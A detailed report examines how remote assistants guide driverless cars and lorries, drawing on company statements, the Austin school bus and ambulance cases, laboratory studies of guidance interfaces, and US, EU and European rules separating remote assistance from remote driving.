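The companies' assurances differ in strength. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", even if the assistant's information is outdated. Nuro's software is designed to override input that could create a safety risk. Interiano wrote that Aurora's vehicles follow a suggestion only if and when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's most specific claim is that its ADS is "designed to refuse" unsafe paths.

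The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded in March 2026 that the school bus case casts doubt on the industry's assurances, and the case does refute the broadest of them. A vehicle that can't tell whether a bus's signals are active can't know that a "no" is wrong, and this would apply to any company's vehicle that asked the same question and relied on the answer. The case doesn't contradict Waymo's narrower claim about unsafe paths, because the path past the bus was clear. Waymo also wrote that its ADS can refuse any guidance "it deems unsafe", but this offers no protection when the vehicle fails to recognise the danger.

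A single case doesn't show how often vehicles accept bad guidance, and the companies have published little information about this. Motional reported no crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo and May Mobility treated the senator's question about such events as confidential. Waymo says it validates the system's performance before every software release, and in 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme. Waymo's summary of the audit mentions training, daily operations and the industry definition of remote assistance, but no test of how many wrong answers the vehicles reject.

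A company could test this in simulation by giving vehicles deliberately wrong guidance of each kind. Counting refusals on the road would be less informative, because a high number could result from either good checks or poor assistants. Regulators could also learn from records of individual cases. German law requires vehicle operators to store the times of approved manoeuvres, the latency and any commands sent from outside, and the authorities can demand this data.

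Koopman's objection is about who is responsible for the facts. AutoVision News reports that under the industry guideline, remote assistance isn't safety-critical, assistants aren't supposed to notice a danger and intervene, and the vehicle keeps full responsibility. Koopman called the guideline useful at the time, but has since argued that assistants do part of the driving.

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a vehicle on a fixed guideway whose operator only has to stop and go at traffic lights. The operator mistakes a red light for green, presses the accelerator and hits somebody crossing. Koopman considers this person a driver even though the vehicle has no steering wheel. An assistant who wrongly reports a green light makes the same mistake. The comparison is weaker after that point, because an ADS can still brake for a person in its path, as it did for the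 moped in San Francisco.

The guideline leaves a gap when only the assistant can tell whether a light is red. If assistants aren't responsible for noticing danger, it may be nobody's job to catch a wrong answer. Koopman therefore thinks it matters more whether the vehicle and the assistant are safe enough together. The companies' lists of what each can refuse or override don't show whether they are.

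### Second assistants, cautious defaults and speed caps

A second assistant can catch some mistakes that the vehicle can't. In the earlier bus example, a "no" from a second assistant cut the chance that the bus's signals were active by about two-thirds, even when the two assistants shared some mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a trial of using a second assistant this way with real assistants.

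Both assistants should look at the scene at the same time. If the second starts only after the first has finished, the answer takes ten seconds instead of five, and the oncoming car travels another 50 metres. Second answers also take up assistants' time. In the invented example of the power cut, 70 assistants could answer 210 requests a minute. If one request in ten needed a second answer, they could handle only 191, and a queue would grow under the ordinary load of 200. A company might therefore reserve second answers for permissions that would be dangerous if the first assistant were wrong, and suspend the requirement for facts that many vehicles confirm at once.

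A cautious default needs fewer staff, since the vehicle stays put when the evidence conflicts. Waymo made a change of this kind in its school bus recall, so that the software no longer prioritises moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus. It is unclear so far how well this works, since most of the reported incidents came after the correction. The default may have worked whenever the software recognised a loading bus, but not otherwise.

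Asking for help is another cautious default, but requests cost money, and both Motional and Waymo present software improvements as a way to need fewer of them. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that counting requests works against safety if it pressures developers to reduce them. A vehicle that wrongly decides it needs no help never receives any guidance to check. Developers would do better to reduce only the requests that review shows were unnecessary, and to count the times a vehicle should have asked and didn't.

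A speed cap limits the harm from mistakes that the other checks miss. When Tesla's operators drive a vehicle remotely, they can take control only at 2 mph or less, from a stationary start, and the ADS then enforces a maximum of 10 mph. Tesla's software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands. For assisted manoeuvres, there seems to be no published comparison of crash rates with and without a cap.

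A low speed cap helps the vehicle stop for stationary hazards. If it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 m/s², it needs 7.5 metres to stop from 6 m/s but only 2.6 metres from 3 m/s. In the oncoming lane, however, driving slowly keeps the vehicle exposed to traffic for longer. At 6 m/s, it passes the lorry in about 5 seconds and needs 83 metres of clear road, compared with 134 metres at 3 m/s. A low cap therefore suits driving over a box that somebody has said is empty. When the vehicle has to use the oncoming lane, the cap should be high enough for it to get back out before the next car arrives.

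## What studies show when the kinds of guidance are compared

Few studies compare the kinds of guidance with one another. In a 2024 literature search, researchers at the Technical University of Munich found six comparisons between direct control, in which a person steers and brakes remotely, and other ways to help a vehicle from a distance. Only one of the six concerned a form of remote assistance. Several laboratory studies have appeared since, mostly measuring effort, speed and preference. How often each kind of guidance leads to a mistake is still largely unknown.

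### Eight experts rate six concepts

The Munich researchers, Brecht and colleagues, tried to fill the gap with a workshop, described in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*. They first looked at why automated vehicles fail, using the disengagement reports that companies testing in California file with the DMV. A disengagement occurs when the ADS switches off or a person in the car takes over.

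An analysis of the reports from December 2020 to November 2021 attributed 865 of 2,629 disengagements to perception (708 to object detection and 157 to lane detection) and 923 to planning (669 to path planning and 254 to trajectory planning). This doesn't support Feiler and Diermeyer's suspicion that the fault usually lies in perception. But the shares depend heavily on who sorts the cases. An analysis of the 2014 to 2020 reports attributed only 14% to perception, compared with 33% in the later one. Both analyses cover test vehicles from five or more years ago, so they provide limited evidence about why today's vehicles request help.

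Brecht and colleagues built five traffic scenes in the CARLA simulator, based on these four causes. Eight experts from universities and companies watched each scene on video but did not operate a real or simulated vehicle. They rated six concepts, three of them forms of remote driving, on speed, mental demand, controllability, the risk from a mistaken input and how well each concept works over a poor connection. They also ranked the concepts for each scene, with 1 as the best.

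| Scene | Perception modification | Choice of a candidate path | Waypoints | Trajectory guidance | Shared control | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object in bad weather | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Unmapped construction site | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Parked car, solid centre line | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Left turn across traffic | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

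The fourth scene closely resembles the street with the lorry. Choosing a path does well there, as expected, but perception modification ties with it. This is odd because the vehicle had perceived the parked car correctly and only lacked permission to cross the line. Some experts may have imagined deleting the line from the vehicle's map. The workshop's broader version of perception modification allowed this, but Feiler and Diermeyer's working version did not.

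Perception modification also ranked first for speed, mental demand and coping with a poor connection, but last for controllability. The experts based its speed ranking on the assumption that the assistant could disconnect once the correction was in, but in Feiler and Diermeyer's design the assistant keeps watching the marked area while the vehicle drives through it. The experts thought choosing a path carried the least risk from a mistaken input because the assistant does so little.

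At the end, the experts gave one overall ranking, which put shared control first and tied choosing a path and perception modification for second. This differs from their rankings for individual scenes, where choosing a path has the best average rank (2.4, against 2.8 for shared control and 3.0 for perception modification). If each scene is weighted by the share of 2021 disengagements it represents, with trajectory planning split equally between its two scenes, perception modification averages 1.8 and choosing a path 1.9. Shared control, at 3.9, falls behind waypoints, at 3.4. Averaging ranks is crude, but these averages suggest that the experts valued shared control more for the range of situations it can handle than for how well it handles the most common failures, and they said so themselves. Half of them thought perception modification couldn't solve the left turn, because nothing in the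 vehicle's perception needed correcting.

Brecht and colleagues therefore recommend using all three. The assistant would modify perception to deal with false objects, and choose a path to deal with static problems that the assistant can see clearly. The assistant would use shared control where traffic keeps changing, somebody has to negotiate with other road users, or the vehicle would otherwise need a long series of decisions.

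The recommendation leaves out waypoints because choosing a path covers similar cases and ranked better on every measure except controllability. This omission is the weakest part of the recommendation, because waypoints ranked above choosing a path at the construction site and the left turn, and a list of candidate paths can lack the right one. If shared control is available, the assistant could drive around the obstacle, but several companies don't allow their assistants to drive.

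### Guiding up to four vehicles through road works

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues had 23 participants guide simulated vehicles through motorway road works, viewed from above. The participants were 24 years old on average and new to remote control. They set waypoints, drew a path by dragging the mouse, or chose from up to three paths suggested by the software. The study calls the drawing method trajectory guidance, but this report counts it as drawing a path because participants set no speeds. Everyone tried each method with one, two, three and four vehicles requesting help at the same time, and had two minutes each time to get them all through.

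| | Choosing a path | Waypoints | Drawing a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, out of 20 (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 (higher is better) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |
| Index of deviation from the lane centre (lower is better) | 95.7 | 131.8 | 129.7 |
| Fewest inputs per vehicle, without zooming | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Order of preference | First | Second | Third |

Participants missed more requests as the number of vehicles grew, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw paths for four vehicles at once. Vehicles also stood unattended longest when participants drew paths and shortest when they chose from a list.

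Much of this gap may come from the number of inputs required. To bring four vehicles through without zooming out, a participant had to make at least 12 choices, set waypoints 28 times or draw 40 stretches of path. Over two minutes, that is one choice every 10 seconds or one drawing every 3 seconds. A short detour round a lorry would need far less drawing, so the gap should be smaller there.

The test also favoured the offered paths in two ways. The list always contained at least one good path, which removed the method's main weakness. The study also judged path quality by distance from the middle of a lane, and the software laid its forward paths along the lanes, so a participant who picked any path from the list would score well without much skill.

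Colley and colleagues conclude that one person could handle up to three requests in parallel, and that people were most satisfied with two. The second conclusion seems to rest on a misreading of the scale, on which a lower score means greater satisfaction. The average score was −0.86 with one vehicle and significantly higher with two, so participants were less satisfied with two. The abstract contains a similar error, reporting lower satisfaction with offered paths, which satisfied people most. Workload also rose, from 5.5 with one vehicle to 7.8 with two and 9.5 with four. People can evidently work on several requests at once, but nothing in the results suggests that they prefer to.

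*Introducing ROADS* recommends offered paths as the default and waypoints as the fallback when none of the paths is suitable. The Munich workshop left waypoints out, but its fallback was shared control, which the ROADS study didn't test. The ROADS fallback is more useful for a company such as Aurora or Motional, whose assistants cannot drive.

### Does correcting perception take less effort?

In their 2022 survey, Majstorović and colleagues could only assume that perception modification burdens people least. Feiler compared it with direct control in a doctoral dissertation from the same university, *Modifizierung der maschinellen Wahrnehmung mittels Teleassistenz* (2022). After training the participants, Feiler measured their mental load with a questionnaire on the load of driving tasks and with sensors that recorded changes in skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and variation in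 the time between heartbeats. According to Brecht and colleagues, the study found that perception modification imposed less mental load than direct control.

Bodily measurements are a useful check on the questionnaire, because participants who guess which answer the researcher hopes for can't easily change their heartbeat to match. But direct control is an easy baseline to beat, since Feiler set out to develop something less tiring because steering from a distance wears people down. The result doesn't show that correcting an object is easier than drawing a path around it. *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* (Kerbl and Diermeyer, 2026) presents an extended version of the concept, which is still being developed in Munich.

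*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation* (Nick, Käppler and Deml, 2025), a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, comes closer to the missing comparison. Its 18 participants viewed recordings of six real street scenes in which a vehicle supposedly needed help. They responded with a pen on a touchscreen by drawing a path, setting waypoints, or tapping one of three buttons to classify the obstacle as free space, a static object or a moving one.

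| | Perception modification | Drawing a path | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 1 to 21 (lower is better) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Average time per request | 28.1 s | 33.6 s | 36.3 s |
| Usability score (higher is better) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Workload was significantly lower for perception modification than for either of the other methods, although the paper's summary says workload didn't differ. The times did not differ significantly. The eight-second gap would matter in an operations centre, but it could be chance, because the study had 18 people and their times varied widely.

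Participants liked waypoints least and found drawing significantly more usable, the reverse of the ROADS result. The equipment may explain the difference, because drawing a line with a pen is natural, while holding down a mouse button and dragging for hundreds of metres is awkward. If so, the choice of pen or mouse can matter as much as the choice between drawing and waypoints, and a company would need to test its own tools before adopting either ranking.

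Nick and colleagues measured how long participants took and how hard the work felt, but not whether their answers were right. This gap matters most for perception modification, where low workload is an advantage only if people still look carefully. An assistant can tap "free" just as quickly when the cardboard box is full of bricks, and the assistant in Austin who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus may also have found the question easy.

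*Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles* (Nick, Lamesic and Deml, 2026), a later study from the same institute, compared choosing a plan with drawing one. It tested 35 people, most of them students, on scenes with a blocked road or unclear perception. The time people took differed by only a few seconds between the two methods. Workload averaged about 47 out of 100 for both, and the differences in usability and user experience were not significant either. The large advantage of offered paths in the ROADS study therefore doesn't carry over to every task. It may depend on long routes, several vehicles and a deadline.

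### Commands instead of paths

An assistant can also name a manoeuvre, such as "bypass from left", and let the vehicle plan the path. This is more specific than approving a plan, but the assistant doesn't have to draw a path. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) describes a tablet interface designed around such commands. When the vehicle recognises why it has stopped, the tablet lists the commands that fit the situation. The assistant can also plot a route on a map or label an object.

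Fourteen people tried the design over video calls. Twelve had operated ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and two had developed systems for doing so. They clicked through a prototype of 175 still screens to deal with a police roadblock, a static obstacle and a turn into heavy traffic. On a usability questionnaire where 1 is best and 7 is worst, the design scored 2.8, about the same as the average from 21 earlier studies of other systems. It scored worse than that average on information quality, at 3.5 against 3.0.

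Thirteen of the 14 participants thought that guiding a vehicle by commands was realistic and desirable. Four of them added that it depends on the situation, and one estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. The busy junction caused the most trouble. Four participants wanted a steering wheel and pedals there, and one explained that a motorcycle might appear and force an immediate change of plan. The experts in the Munich workshop also preferred remote driving for turning across traffic.

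Some commands were also ambiguous. Several participants wanted changes to "progress slowly", and one asked whether the vehicle would slide and then stop, or move a fixed distance and then stop. On the street with the lorry, an assistant who expected the vehicle to stop after two metres could send it into the oncoming lane if it kept going. Before the assistant confirms the command, the interface would have to show where the vehicle will stop.

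Tener and Lanir expected commands to save time but ended up unsure, because the assistant may have to watch the vehicle carry out each one. Suppose that giving a command takes 5 seconds, drawing a path takes 20, and the vehicle needs 30 seconds to pass the lorry. If the assistant can leave right after giving the instruction, one person can handle four times as many requests with commands as with paths. If the assistant has to stay until the vehicle has passed, the sessions last 35 and 50 seconds, and one person can handle only about 40% more requests with commands. The prototype couldn't show whether commands save time, because its vehicles didn't move. The researchers planned a direct comparison with remote driving as their next step.

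An assistant who acts quickly may understand less of what is happening on the street. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) mentions an earlier test in which 13 people used a waypoint interface built for public transport. They reported low workload and high usability, but their awareness of the situation was only medium.

### What vehicles ask about now

Field evidence is scarcer than laboratory evidence. The clearest figure is the fall in the share of Motional's remote interactions that concern unusual static obstacles, from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by early 2026. This could mean that requests about obstacles became rarer, that other requests became more common, or both. For example, if Motional's vehicles had 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 would have concerned static obstacles and ten other things. If those other requests stayed at ten over the same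 distance, the total is now below 11, and the vehicles need help far less often. If the total is still 100, requests about other things have risen from ten to 94, and the vehicles need help just as often as before.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles receive help, so the figures aren't enough to distinguish these cases. But unless Motional's interactions per mile have multiplied, its vehicles now need much less help with static obstacles than before.

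Most of the laboratory studies rely on static obstacles. The ROADS participants steered round road works, and three of the five Munich scenes involved a parked car or a false object. If other companies' experience resembles Motional's, researchers have ranked the kinds of guidance on the requests that better software removes first. None of the comparisons includes a simple yes or no to the vehicle's proposal, although approvals are one of the two main forms of help that Motional's assistants give.

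In the studies, each request also stays open until a person deals with it, whereas at Waymo the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. The requests left for people probably involve situations that are slower to clear up or harder to judge than average, and a method that works well on typical scenes may do worse on them.

### Mistakes too rare for a laboratory

A small expert panel can judge what a method is unable to do. For example, the experts in Munich could tell without a trial that relabelling objects doesn't help a vehicle find a gap in oncoming traffic. Their estimates of speed and mental demand are much less reliable, because they saw only diagrams of the concepts and may have pictured them differently.

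Simulators are good for comparing effort because every participant faces the same street and uses every method. The ROADS study had 23 participants, enough to detect fairly large differences in workload, and it found such differences. It left out connection delays, and its participants had only a short introduction to the tools, whereas Motional trains its assistants for about 60 days. Its sessions averaged 80 minutes, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, and nobody has tested which kind of guidance works best near the end of a shift that long.

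Tests with real vehicles are possible. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people remotely drove full-scale vehicles around a course and had to park between cones and stop at a line. But that study compared displays for remote driving rather than kinds of guidance, and the Aachen test of trajectory guidance had only one operator.

No study of this size can measure rare mistakes. If people make no errors in *n* independent attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Each method in the ROADS study handled 230 requests, so even with no errors, the true rate could have been as high as one serious mistake in 77 requests. In the earlier school bus example, the assistant could be wrong about no more than one active bus in 2,400. Demonstrating that would take about 7,200 correct answers in a row, or 400 participants each answering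 18 requests, the number each participant answered in the first Karlsruhe study.

At the hypothetical pace used in the power cut example, Waymo's 70 assistants would give 7,200 answers in about 35 minutes, but collecting enough answers about school buses alone would take far longer. Waymo already samples requests for quality control and scores its assistants on correctness, and Tesla audits random sessions to see whether the operator took the right action. Sorting those results by kind of guidance would show which kind leads to the most mistakes, if the reviewers can establish the right answer independently.

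## Where guidance ends and remote driving begins

The guidance described above leaves the driving to the ADS. In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle does part of the driving, and some laws set stricter conditions for that person. Most companies say their staff do not drive, but a few of their tools come close to letting them do so.

### What the standards count as assistance

In 2021, SAE International added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving" to J3016, its vocabulary for driving automation, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). In the standard's examples of assistance, a remote person supplies a path round unexpected roadworks, or tells a stopped vehicle that the object ahead is only an empty bag.

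The 2023 best practice from SAE International's industry consortium goes into more detail, and an appendix to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) summarises its definitions. Remote driving is the real-time performance of part or all of the dynamic driving task, or of the fallback, which means bringing the vehicle to safety after a failure. Remote assistance only supplies information or advice. The best practice gives five examples of assistance:

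- confirming or changing a manoeuvre plan
- confirming or changing a trajectory plan
- classifying an unknown object, or adding context about how it may move
- temporarily modifying a driving policy
- temporarily changing a zone, for instance by closing an area after an emergency.

Choosing a destination or a departure time counts as dispatch, which is neither assistance nor driving.

The second example seems to conflict with the Munich researchers' survey, which classes trajectory guidance as remote driving. In trajectory guidance, the vehicle just follows the path and speeds the person sets. The two sources agree only if changing a trajectory plan means proposing a change that the ADS can refuse.

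### Tactical decisions are part of driving

A deeper problem with the definitions is that guidance can itself be part of the driving task. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules adopted in April 2026, lists manoeuvre planning as part of the dynamic driving task. An assistant who tells the vehicle to pass a lorry on the left has therefore made a decision that belongs to that task. If remote driving means performing any part of the task, the assistant has arguably driven.

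The industry's distinction between guidance and remote driving depends on two words in the definition, "real-time" and "performance". The assistant answers once, usually while the vehicle is stopped, and the ADS then decides when to go and how to steer. The French Ministry for Transportation makes a similar distinction between an instruction and a pure command. The system must take an instruction into account, but it must also keep people safe while carrying it out, and it remains responsible for the manoeuvre.

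This works well for a single suggestion but less well when the person's choice overrides the vehicle's. Even then, the ministry accepts that the ADS can be doing all of the driving. If a person overruled the ADS at every junction, that claim would be true mainly by definition.

A more practical test is what happens if the person responds late. If an assistant takes ten seconds longer to approve a path, the vehicle waits ten more seconds behind the lorry. If a remote driver looks away for ten seconds at 10 mph, the vehicle travels 45 metres with nobody steering. Approvals, candidate paths and waypoints all count as guidance under this test, provided the vehicle keeps checking for itself.

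The "ignore" polygon that Feiler and Diermeyer designed does not pass the test, because the assistant must withdraw it in time if somebody steps into the marked area. Under the best practice, this would probably count as assistance, because the assistant is correcting how the vehicle classifies an object. But the British standards body BSI (2023) counts any monitoring "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving. By that definition, the assistant is driving for as long as the polygon is in force, even without touching a steering control.

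### Moving a stopped car at 2 mph

Waymo's tool for fast roads is harder to classify as guidance or remote driving. If a vehicle stops in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent in the United States can prompt it to move a short distance forward, at 2 mph and fixed steering angles, until it has left the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Suppose the vehicle has to move three metres sideways. With a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and the front wheels turned 20 degrees, first one way and then the other, it has to drive about 10 metres, which takes 11 seconds at 2 mph. A car at 65 mph covers nearly 320 metres in that time. Moving the vehicle is therefore dangerous, but so is leaving it in a traffic lane until somebody collects it.

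At this low speed, the vehicle doesn't travel far before a late reaction takes effect. If the agent needs 1.5 seconds to notice a person on the shoulder and the messages take 0.3 seconds in total, the vehicle moves another 1.6 metres before it begins to brake. That is still enough to hit someone standing close to the bumper, so it matters whether the ADS keeps looking for obstacles during the manoeuvre and can stop by itself. If it does, the tool resembles a very restricted path suggestion, but if it only carries out the prompt, the agent is driving, though slowly and with few choices. Waymo's description doesn't make clear which is the case, although the company says in general that its ADS can refuse unsafe guidance and that nobody can start driving one of its vehicles remotely.

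In 2025, outside auditors from TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's assistance centres, checking whether the work there met the definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving. According to Waymo, the auditors confirmed that its policies and practices followed the 2023 best practice. The company believes it was the first to undergo such an audit.

The audit is good evidence that Waymo's agents don't routinely drive. It provides less evidence about the 2 mph tool, which the auditors could not have seen in live use, and Waymo doesn't mention whether they examined it. The auditors also measured Waymo against the industry's own definition of assistance. Interiano told the senator that Aurora "led the charge" in the consortium to define the function. The companies that build these systems may well understand them best, but they also benefit from a broad definition.

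### Tesla's nudges and direct control

Tesla gives its operators a wider range of commands. They can move a vehicle a short distance forward or backward, change its destination or a waypoint, lock and unlock the doors, and reboot systems. If everything else fails, they can take direct control at up to 10 mph.

| Tool | What the person decides | How the 2023 definitions would class it |
|---|---|---|
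| Tesla: change of destination or waypoint | Where the trip goes | Dispatch, if the waypoint is a stop on the route |
| Tesla: change of driving path | Which way to go round something | Assistance, if the ADS can refuse or adjust the path |
| Tesla: forward or reverse nudge | That the vehicle moves now, and in which direction | Unclear |
| Waymo: 2 mph prompt | That the vehicle moves now, towards the shoulder | Unclear |
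| Tesla: direct control | Steering and speed | Remote driving |

The nudge raises the same question as Waymo's tool. Tesla says all remote actions take place within a "validated safety envelope", which includes limits on speed and acceleration, but doesn't say whether the ADS would stop a nudge if somebody walked behind the car.

Direct control is remote driving, even if Tesla rarely uses it and the speed cap makes it safer. The company says its vehicles "are not remotely driven under normal operations" and describes the capability as a last resort for moving a vehicle out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee.

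### An ambulance in Austin

A case in Austin, Texas, shows why a company might want this capability. Early one Sunday in March 2026, a Waymo vehicle was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting. It tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* uses a bystander's video to reconstruct what happened next.

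A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's specialists. He got in about 30 seconds later. With Waymo's help, he took nearly another minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

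Waymo's 2 mph tool would not have suited this street, because Waymo designed it for moving a car onto the shoulder of a fast road. A tool like Tesla's might have been quicker than the officer, who took a minute and a half. In the Aachen test of trajectory guidance, handing the vehicle over to the remote operator took about 36 seconds, and a car moving at 2 mph covers five metres in less than six seconds, so a remote driver with a similar system could have cleared some space in roughly 40 seconds. But the operator would have been moving a car among frightened people in the dark, seeing only what the cameras showed, while the officer could look around and talk to them.

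Instead of remote driving, an assistant might also have told the car to abandon the U-turn and pull forward, if the ADS could find a safe path. Axios describes a car trying to do two things at once, a problem that guidance can sometimes solve. It isn't clear whether an assistant tried to guide the car.

Cooper Lohr of the consumer organisation Consumer Reports called the blockage "an unacceptable operational failure" and argued that a system that can't cope with sirens in a crisis shouldn't be on the road. A remote driving tool would address only part of this objection, because the ambulance would still have had to wait for someone to connect to the vehicle.

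### Different names for similar work

Legislators and standards bodies divide the same work differently. The table lists what each set of rules lets the remote person do without counting as a driver.

| Where | Name for the role | What the person may do |
|---|---|---|
| France | Remote intervention | Order, modify or interrupt a manoeuvre; acknowledge one that the system proposes; activate or deactivate the system; change the route or stops |
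| European Union | Remote intervention | Carry out the tasks of an on-board operator where this is safe |
| Germany | Technical supervision | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle |
| United Kingdom (BSI vocabulary) | Remote assistance | Give information, support or revised goals, without immediate safety-critical intervention |
| California | Remote assistance | Give information, advice or revised goals; alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition |

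France's Decree 2021-873 comes closest to listing the kinds of guidance. It includes acknowledging a proposed manoeuvre, which is manoeuvre confirmation, and giving an instruction to perform or modify one, which could cover choosing or drawing a path. Correcting an object's class doesn't clearly fit any item on the list. The decree also includes route changes, which the American best practice assigns to dispatch. Sending a shuttle round a fire is therefore an intervention under the French decree, but may only be dispatch under the American best practice.

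The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles is stricter about remote driving. According to the French Ministry for Transportation's summary, the remote operator "shall not drive", and the ADS must continue to perform the whole driving task. If the operator is part of the safety concept, the vehicle must provide views of its interior and surroundings, and the operator must be able to open a powered door. The regulation also treats stranded vehicles differently from Tesla. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, a person standing within 10 metres and in direct sight of the vehicle may drive it at low speed with a handheld control. In a case like Austin's, that person would be able to see the crowd but would have to reach the scene first.

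Germany's road traffic act defines the technical supervisor as a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it.

The British and Californian definitions differ most in how they treat a person who watches a moving vehicle and can stop it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. BSI likewise excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. In California, an assistant may alert the ADS that it needs to fall back. The California DMV's marked-up draft of January 2026 also contains wording in which the assistant would "provide a command" to reach a minimal risk condition. The adopted text includes only the alert, which formally leaves the decision with the ADS, although the result should be the same for someone standing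 in front of the car.

California's definitions also refer to the 2021 edition of J3016, so the edition that SAE published in 2026 doesn't automatically change them.

### What depends on the label

In California, a remote driver needs a permit from the DMV. The January draft included a joint permit for remote assistants and remote drivers, but the adopted form is for drivers only. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out several other consequences of this distinction.

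Classifying remote assistants as remote drivers would have the clearest consequences for lorries. The remote driver of a heavy lorry must hold a licence for that type of vehicle and may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Remote drivers of cars have no such limit. Aurora's specialists, who work 12-hour shifts in Texas and Pennsylvania, need only a basic driving licence. If California treated them as remote drivers, Aurora would need people with commercial licences and would have to show that no more than 11 hours of each shift counted as driving.

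The label also affects what a company reports. California now requires companies to report immobilisations, which are stops in an active traffic lane where someone then has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must include how long the vehicle stood there and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. A company therefore has to report a stop if a remote driver moves the stuck vehicle a few metres, but not if an assistant frees it by suggesting a path. A nudge could be classed as either, so companies have a reason to call it assistance.

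Responsibility for breaking a traffic rule may also shift when a person starts driving remotely. When a vehicle commits a violation in autonomous mode, a Californian police officer can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, for which the rules set no specific penalty. A vehicle under full remote control is no longer in autonomous mode. California defines a driver as somebody who drives the vehicle or is in physical control of it, which appears to include the person at the remote controls. So if an assistant wrongly says that a school bus isn't loading and the vehicle passes it, the notice goes to the company, whereas a remote driver who steers past the bus may get the ticket. Who would pay compensation after a crash would also depend on what the company had asked that person to do and how it had trained them.

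Some licensing rules don't depend on whether a worker is classed as a remote assistant or a remote driver. The DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign driving licence is valid for this work, so both assistants and remote drivers could help vehicles in California from abroad. In France, even a person who only acknowledges a manoeuvre, without driving, must have authorisation and a licence for the category of vehicle.

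### Why companies and critics disagree

The companies give practical reasons for not letting remote assistants drive. Waymo argues that remote driving is far more sensitive to delays than assistance. Aurora cites security, since its lorries have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration that an employee or intruder could use to take them over. Both reasons are sound, and they also count against adding direct control for the rare case in which it would help.

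The companies are less consistent in what they compare the work to. Interiano likened Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who support human lorry drivers. Waymo rejected Senator Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatchers, saying that those dispatchers follow a whole flight, while its agents answer one request and move on to another vehicle.

Markey worries that remote assistants have more influence than the word "assistance" suggests. In a letter quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026), he warned that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". That phrase fits direct control much better than answering a vehicle's questions. If Waymo's onboard checks work as the company describes, an intruder limited to ordinary assistance tools couldn't steer a vehicle into a crowd.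 Waymo also reserves its 2 mph tool for staff in the United States. But false answers sent to many vehicles at once could strand them or send them past loading school buses, so the assistance tools need protection too.

### Proposals in Congress

On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill that would set standards for remote assistance operators' location and qualifications, connection latency, and reporting. Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices. There seems to be no public record yet of the bill's introduction.

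The value of regulation will depend partly on its definitions. Markey uses "remote assistance operator" for everyone from a Waymo agent who answers a question to a Tesla operator who takes control. A single latency limit for that whole group would be either too loose for steering or needlessly strict for approving a path. A reporting requirement would suit both kinds of work, particularly if companies had to count approvals, path changes, nudges and direct control separately.

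Other proposals deal with parts of the subject:

- In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Supporters say it would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).
- A federal bill on driverless lorries would bar the Transportation Secretary from exempting their operators from certain existing safety rules, including some on remote personnel, as CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* reports.
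- The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released as a discussion draft, would lift restrictions on driverless lorries. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects it to cut the present patchwork of state rules "to tatters".

California's legislators have considered going further than the DMV. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) describes a bill that, as of April, would set requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers and local technicians who attend incidents, backed by civil penalties. A federal law that overrode state rules could remove such requirements and California's distinction between assistants and drivers, unless Congress wrote its own.
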